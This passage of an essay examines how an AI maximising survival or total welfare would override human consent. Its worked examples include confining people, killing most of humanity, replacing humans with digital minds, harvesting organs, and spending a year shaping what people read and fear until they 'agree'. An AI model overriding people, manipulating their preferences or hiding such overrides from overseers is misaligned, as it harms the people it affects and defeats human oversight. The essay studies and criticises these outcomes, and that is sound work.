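and choose the plan with the highest expected score. Here *q* is how much of the quantity each person holds, such as 1 for being alive, or their lifetime welfare.

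The sum has no term for who people are or what they have refused. Two worlds with the same total count as equally good even if different people live in them, so replacing someone with a newcomer who has the same *q* is no loss. People's choices matter only through their effect on the total. A motorcyclist puts some of that total at risk by riding, and confining her protects it. Someone who might switch off the AI threatens much more of it, because the AI predicts that the total would be lower without its work.

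People also use resources. Suppose a person uses *r* units of food, energy and land, and the best alternative use would add *λ* to the total for each unit. The score is then higher without that person whenever

$$\lambda r > q$$

An AI that maximises human survival or total welfare doesn't have to be hostile to people to override their consent. To such an AI, a person's body is also a resource. In Harris's survival lottery, the donor dies because his organs would add more to the total if they were transplanted into other people.

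### Three goals and what they permit

An AI that maximises the number of people alive could favour confinement. In a country of one million people, keeping everybody in safe buildings might prevent 2,000 deaths a year from accidents and violence and cause 500 from despair and inactivity, leaving 1,500 more people alive each year. Forcing women to have 1,500 more children a year would increase the population by the same amount.

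An AI that maximised the probability of humanity's survival could kill almost everyone to raise it. Suppose eight billion free people have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding extinction this century. If the AI killed all but 100,000 and kept them in sealed shelters, with nobody outside to build a dangerous weapon, the chance might rise to 95 per cent. The AI's score would then be higher, even though the expected number of survivors, ignoring births, would fall from 7.2 billion to 95,000.

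Maximising total welfare does not require humans. Suppose there are 1,000 units of energy. A human needs 10 units for a life worth 50 units of welfare, while a digital mind (conscious software) needs one unit for a life worth 20. The energy could support 100 humans, with a total welfare of 5,000, or 1,000 digital minds, with a total of 20,000. The AI would replace the humans, even though each digital mind has a worse life than each human.

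| Plan | Number of people alive | Probability that humanity survives | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confine everyone, with fewer deaths but much misery | Favours | Indifferent, unless free people could cause extinction | Rejects if the misery outweighs the extra years |
| Kill nearly everyone to make a small group safer | Rejects | Favours | Depends on the welfare of later generations |
| Replace humans with digital minds | Rejects | Rejects | Favours if they get more welfare from the same resources |
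| Kill one person for organs that save four | Favours | Indifferent | Usually favours |

A designer could make some of the worst plans less attractive by combining the three goals. The organ plan would still usually score well, because it doesn't conflict with any of the goals.

### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that always gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone to give it everything. Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we cannot imagine such a being, because outweighing the misery of billions would require a life millions of times better than any we know. But he accepted that a vast population could have the same effect.

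A utility monster gains far more welfare than other people from each extra unit of resources, even if its life isn't wonderful. Suppose a person with *x* units has a welfare of *a* ln *x*. Dividing resources in proportion to *a* then maximises total welfare. If 1,000 ordinary people have an *a* of 1 and the monster has an *a* of one million, the monster gets 99.9 per cent of the resources. But 999,000 digital minds with an *a* of 1 would also get 99.9 per cent between them, although each gains no more from an extra unit than a human with the same resources does.

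In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that if software can have welfare at all, there are many ways to create beings that get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. Digital minds might copy themselves quickly, live on fewer resources, think faster than humans or feel more intense pleasure. Once they existed, a simple utilitarian would have to give them everything and let humanity perish when it was no longer useful.

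Shulman and Bostrom don't endorse that conclusion, but point out that ordinary principles of equality cause trouble too. If minds that copy themselves rapidly had the same right to a basic income as humans, an equal payment would soon be too small for a human to live on. If these minds could vote, they would soon control taxes and property.

As a compromise, they suggest giving 99.99 per cent of resources to the digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. A total utilitarian would consider this almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything themselves, because the digital economy would be so rich. This is a sensible bargain between people with different values, but an AI whose only goal was total welfare would reject it, because the last 0.01 per cent would produce more welfare if it went to digital minds too.

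AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that this is a practical danger because utilitarians have so much influence at AI companies. It cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction, but warns that some might risk it for a huge amount of future welfare.

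The essay is right about what an unlimited welfare maximiser would do. Its evidence about particular people is weaker, because it relies heavily on marriages, a shared house and links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. It recommends Eigenism instead, which gives more weight to the welfare of those one is more closely connected to. This explains why parents may favour their children, but an AI's closest connections might be with copies of itself. Eigenism also doesn't protect people who refuse consent. A surgeon who followed it would have even more reason to take a stranger's organs if the five patients were her friends.

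### Utilitarian replies

A utilitarian can oppose building this AI. People cooperate with a system they trust, so an AI that respected their refusals might produce better results than one that overrode them. This is a good reason for designers to build in rights. But the argument protects people less if the AI itself respects rights only for the sake of the results, because a very capable AI might be able to override someone secretly, without causing the public fear that could make Harris's lottery fail.

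A better reply is that the AI may miscalculate. Suppose it wants to kill one person to save five, and such plans work 99 times in 100. The other time it has misunderstood something and causes a net loss of 1,000 lives. The expected gain from each plan is

$$0.99 \times 4 - 0.01 \times 1000 = -6.04$$

Utilitarian designers should therefore forbid all such killings. Errors will also be especially common among the plans the AI selects, because the plans that look best are often those whose benefits it has overestimated. But this argument supports a ban only while the AI makes enough mistakes. If the failure rate fell to 1 in 1,000, each killing would save about three lives on average.

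Uncertainty about morality is an even less reliable safeguard. Suppose designers give a 10 per cent chance to a theory on which replacing humanity gains a million units of value, and a 90 per cent chance to one on which it loses 10,000. Replacement has an expected gain of 91,000 units. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some ways of handling moral uncertainty lead to this result, though they find it more plausible to reserve some resources for existing humans.

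Other utilitarians count only people who already exist. On this view, the AI has no reason to create happy digital minds, and has a reason not to if they would harm existing people. This rules out replacing people with them only until somebody creates the minds, because they then exist and count too. A strict version also gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. Nor does the view protect the donor in the survival lottery, because the patients who need his organs already exist.

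### When a refusal could lead to extinction

Rights are hardest to defend when respecting them might end humanity. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers what would happen if somebody discovered an easy way for one person to destroy a city. He thinks it plausible that more than one in a million people, or over 8,000 worldwide, would use it whatever the punishment. Halving that number might reduce the danger by only 5 or 10 per cent, because even a few attackers could be enough.

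Bostrom describes a system that might work, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software analyses the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious, and they can question the wearer or send police. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's output. He also expects that, after several cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only days ahead, governments could build it early and leave it mostly unused.

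He doesn't conclude that they should, and he warns that such a system could protect a tyranny from rebellion and make people afraid to say anything unusual. But his example is a serious problem for a consent constraint. A voluntary tag would be nearly useless, because the people it was meant to stop would refuse to wear it.

A defender of rights can accept some of this. Nobody has a right to prepare a massacre, so the police may stop a plotter without his consent. Wearing a camera is a much smaller burden than losing a heart, and everyone who wears one gets some protection in return. Locking up innocent people is much harder to defend, since they would lose years of their lives because of a threat posed by others.

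A more extreme case tests the right not to be killed. Suppose a disease will kill everyone except one immune woman, and doctors can make a cure only by removing tissue she needs to live. She refuses. An absolutist must say that the doctors should let everyone else die, because they didn't cause the disease and would kill nobody by respecting her refusal. Few people would find that a good enough reason. The judges in the hijacked-aircraft case left open whether citizens might have to die to save the whole community. A threshold view would let the doctors proceed, which seems more plausible than letting humanity end.

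This exception still wouldn't justify making survival an AI's only goal. The doctors know what will happen, whereas an AI would usually deal with small changes in probability. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 of today's eight billion people on average, so an AI that counted lives would kill up to 7,999 people to achieve it. If it also counted future generations, it would accept far more deaths. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* quotes an earlier estimate by Bostrom that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Existential risk includes extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential.

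Nobody can measure a tiny change in the risk of extinction, and almost anyone's freedom might affect the risk by that much. If overriding a right to prevent extinction is ever justified, it is only when the danger is nearly certain and nothing less drastic would work. Designers would have to add these conditions as limits on the AI, because a goal of maximising survival does not include them.

### The risk to people who never agreed

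Building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, might itself put everyone at risk, including people who never agreed to it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examines whether the risk could be worth taking, counting only people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

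In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. When *x* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{or} \quad x < 0.97$$

This break-even point for average life expectancy depends on the enormous gain. If successful superintelligence raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the break-even point would be 33 per cent. Bostrom's later models include safety research, testing and a preference for years that come sooner. In many of them, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

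The average also hides a conflict between generations. Suppose superintelligence would give each survivor 20 extra years. An 80-year-old with eight years left gains on average if the risk of death is below 71 per cent, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left gains only if it is below 25 per cent. At a risk of 50 per cent, launching it would raise the older person's expected remaining years from eight to 14 but cut the younger person's from 60 to 40. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch.

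In ordinary surgery, however, the patient decides. Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, doesn't mention consent. He thinks requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes that developers at least get the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. When the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that ordinary people want things a count of life-years leaves out, such as for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he was studying one part of a more complex view, which he wouldn't defend as the whole truth.

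That is a fair defence of the paper, but not of a company that acted on its results. Haggstrom is right that the people at risk should have a say, though a majority vote isn't individual consent. If 60 per cent of eight billion people voted yes, 3.2 billion would still face a risk they hadn't accepted. Governments impose some risks this way, for example by allowing cars on the roads, but they have less excuse when the risk is that everyone dies.

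Supporters of an early launch can answer that a ban would also be imposed on people who had not agreed to it, because some sick people would die without the cures they wanted to gamble on. Harris has Y and Z make this argument. It has some force, but a government that refuses to build superintelligence leaves those patients with diseases they already have, while a company that launches it exposes healthy people to a new danger.

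### Agency as a goal, and manufactured consent

One response is to make people's wishes part of the AI's goal. An intent-aligned AI tries to do what people intend, so it should not confine people who want to go out. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that this is not enough, because the AI can also change what people want. An AI scored on whether people approve of its plans can raise its score by finding better plans or by making people easier to please.

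The researchers illustrated the problem with a simulated person who repeatedly chose among four options with the same average reward. When only random influences changed how much the person valued each option, the person kept choosing all four. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever option seemed best and slightly raised how much the person valued it. Each nudge was a two-hundredth the size of the random influence, but over 10,000 steps the person came to choose almost nothing but the recommended option.

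The model is very simple, and its result is not surprising. If random pushes are equally likely to go up or down, 10,000 of them typically leave a net change of about 100 pushes. The same number of pushes in one direction, each a two-hundredth as large, adds up to 50, so a small but consistent influence can have half the net effect of much larger random ones. The experiment doesn't show how strongly a real AI would influence people.

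Mitelut and colleagues therefore propose making human agency a separate goal. They define agency as the value of the goals a person will be able to pursue in future, counting both how worthwhile the goals are and whether the person can achieve them. After an action, the score is

$$K' = \sum_i u_i\, f(g_i)$$

where *f* is the new value of goal *g*. The factor *u* is 1 if that value has not fallen, and a penalty factor *ζ* if it has. Suppose a woman has three goals worth 5 each, so her agency is 15. An AI's plan would raise one to 12 and reduce the others to 2. A simple sum would rise to 16, but if *ζ* is 0.5 the score is 12 + 1 + 1 = 14, and the plan fails.

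The penalty discourages an AI from narrowing someone's life to a single pursuit, but the plan would still pass if it raised the favoured goal to 20. Mitelut and colleagues want to account for losses of agency that no economic gain could justify. A large negative *ζ* would heavily penalise partial losses but not the complete loss of a goal, because the formula multiplies *ζ* by the goal's remaining value, which is then zero. Multiplying *ζ* by the size of the loss instead would fix this.

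An AI can also add up agency across people, and the version Mitelut and colleagues prefer does so. If the young man on Thomson's operating table and his five potential recipients each have goals worth 15, killing him preserves 75 units of agency and sparing him preserves 15, so the formula selects the operation. Their practical suggestion, that the AI check each action against basic rights such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, is better because such a check could work as a constraint.

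Even a strict consent constraint only rules out plans that lack consent at the moment of acting, so a very capable AI could still plan to produce the consent first. Suppose an AI is trying to move 1,000 people into safe buildings and only 300 agree. It could spend a year choosing what each of the other 700 reads, whom they meet and what they fear. If all 1,000 then said yes, the program would detect no override. Bostrom considers changing people's motives as a way to prevent attacks and thinks it would be very hard to change nearly everyone's, but an AI that could do so would have little need to overrule anyone.

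People might not notice that an AI had overridden their consent. Mitelut and colleagues cite evidence that people can feel in control of actions they did not cause, so asking them whether they decided freely would not establish that they did. Asking whether they were glad afterwards would not establish it either, because the AI could influence that answer too.

Designers could make the AI use only the preferences people had before it began to influence them. In the simulation, a version of this reduced the loss of options but did not prevent it. It would also stop people from changing their minds for good reasons. A patient who accepts an operation after a doctor explains it has changed what she wants, and the explanation improves her consent. Designers could also limit how far the AI may influence people's values. This preserved the simulated person's options, but nobody knows how to measure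 such influence in real life.

The doctor's explanation is acceptable partly because she would have given the same facts even if they had led the patient to refuse, and would then have left the patient alone. Kleingeld's account of consent similarly requires the agent to be prepared to give up the plan if the other person says no. An AI that only maximises survival or welfare cannot meet this condition, because each refusal lowers its expected score and gives it a reason to keep persuading. Outside inspectors could check whether it presents information honestly and stops when people refuse, but they would need information from sources other than the AI.
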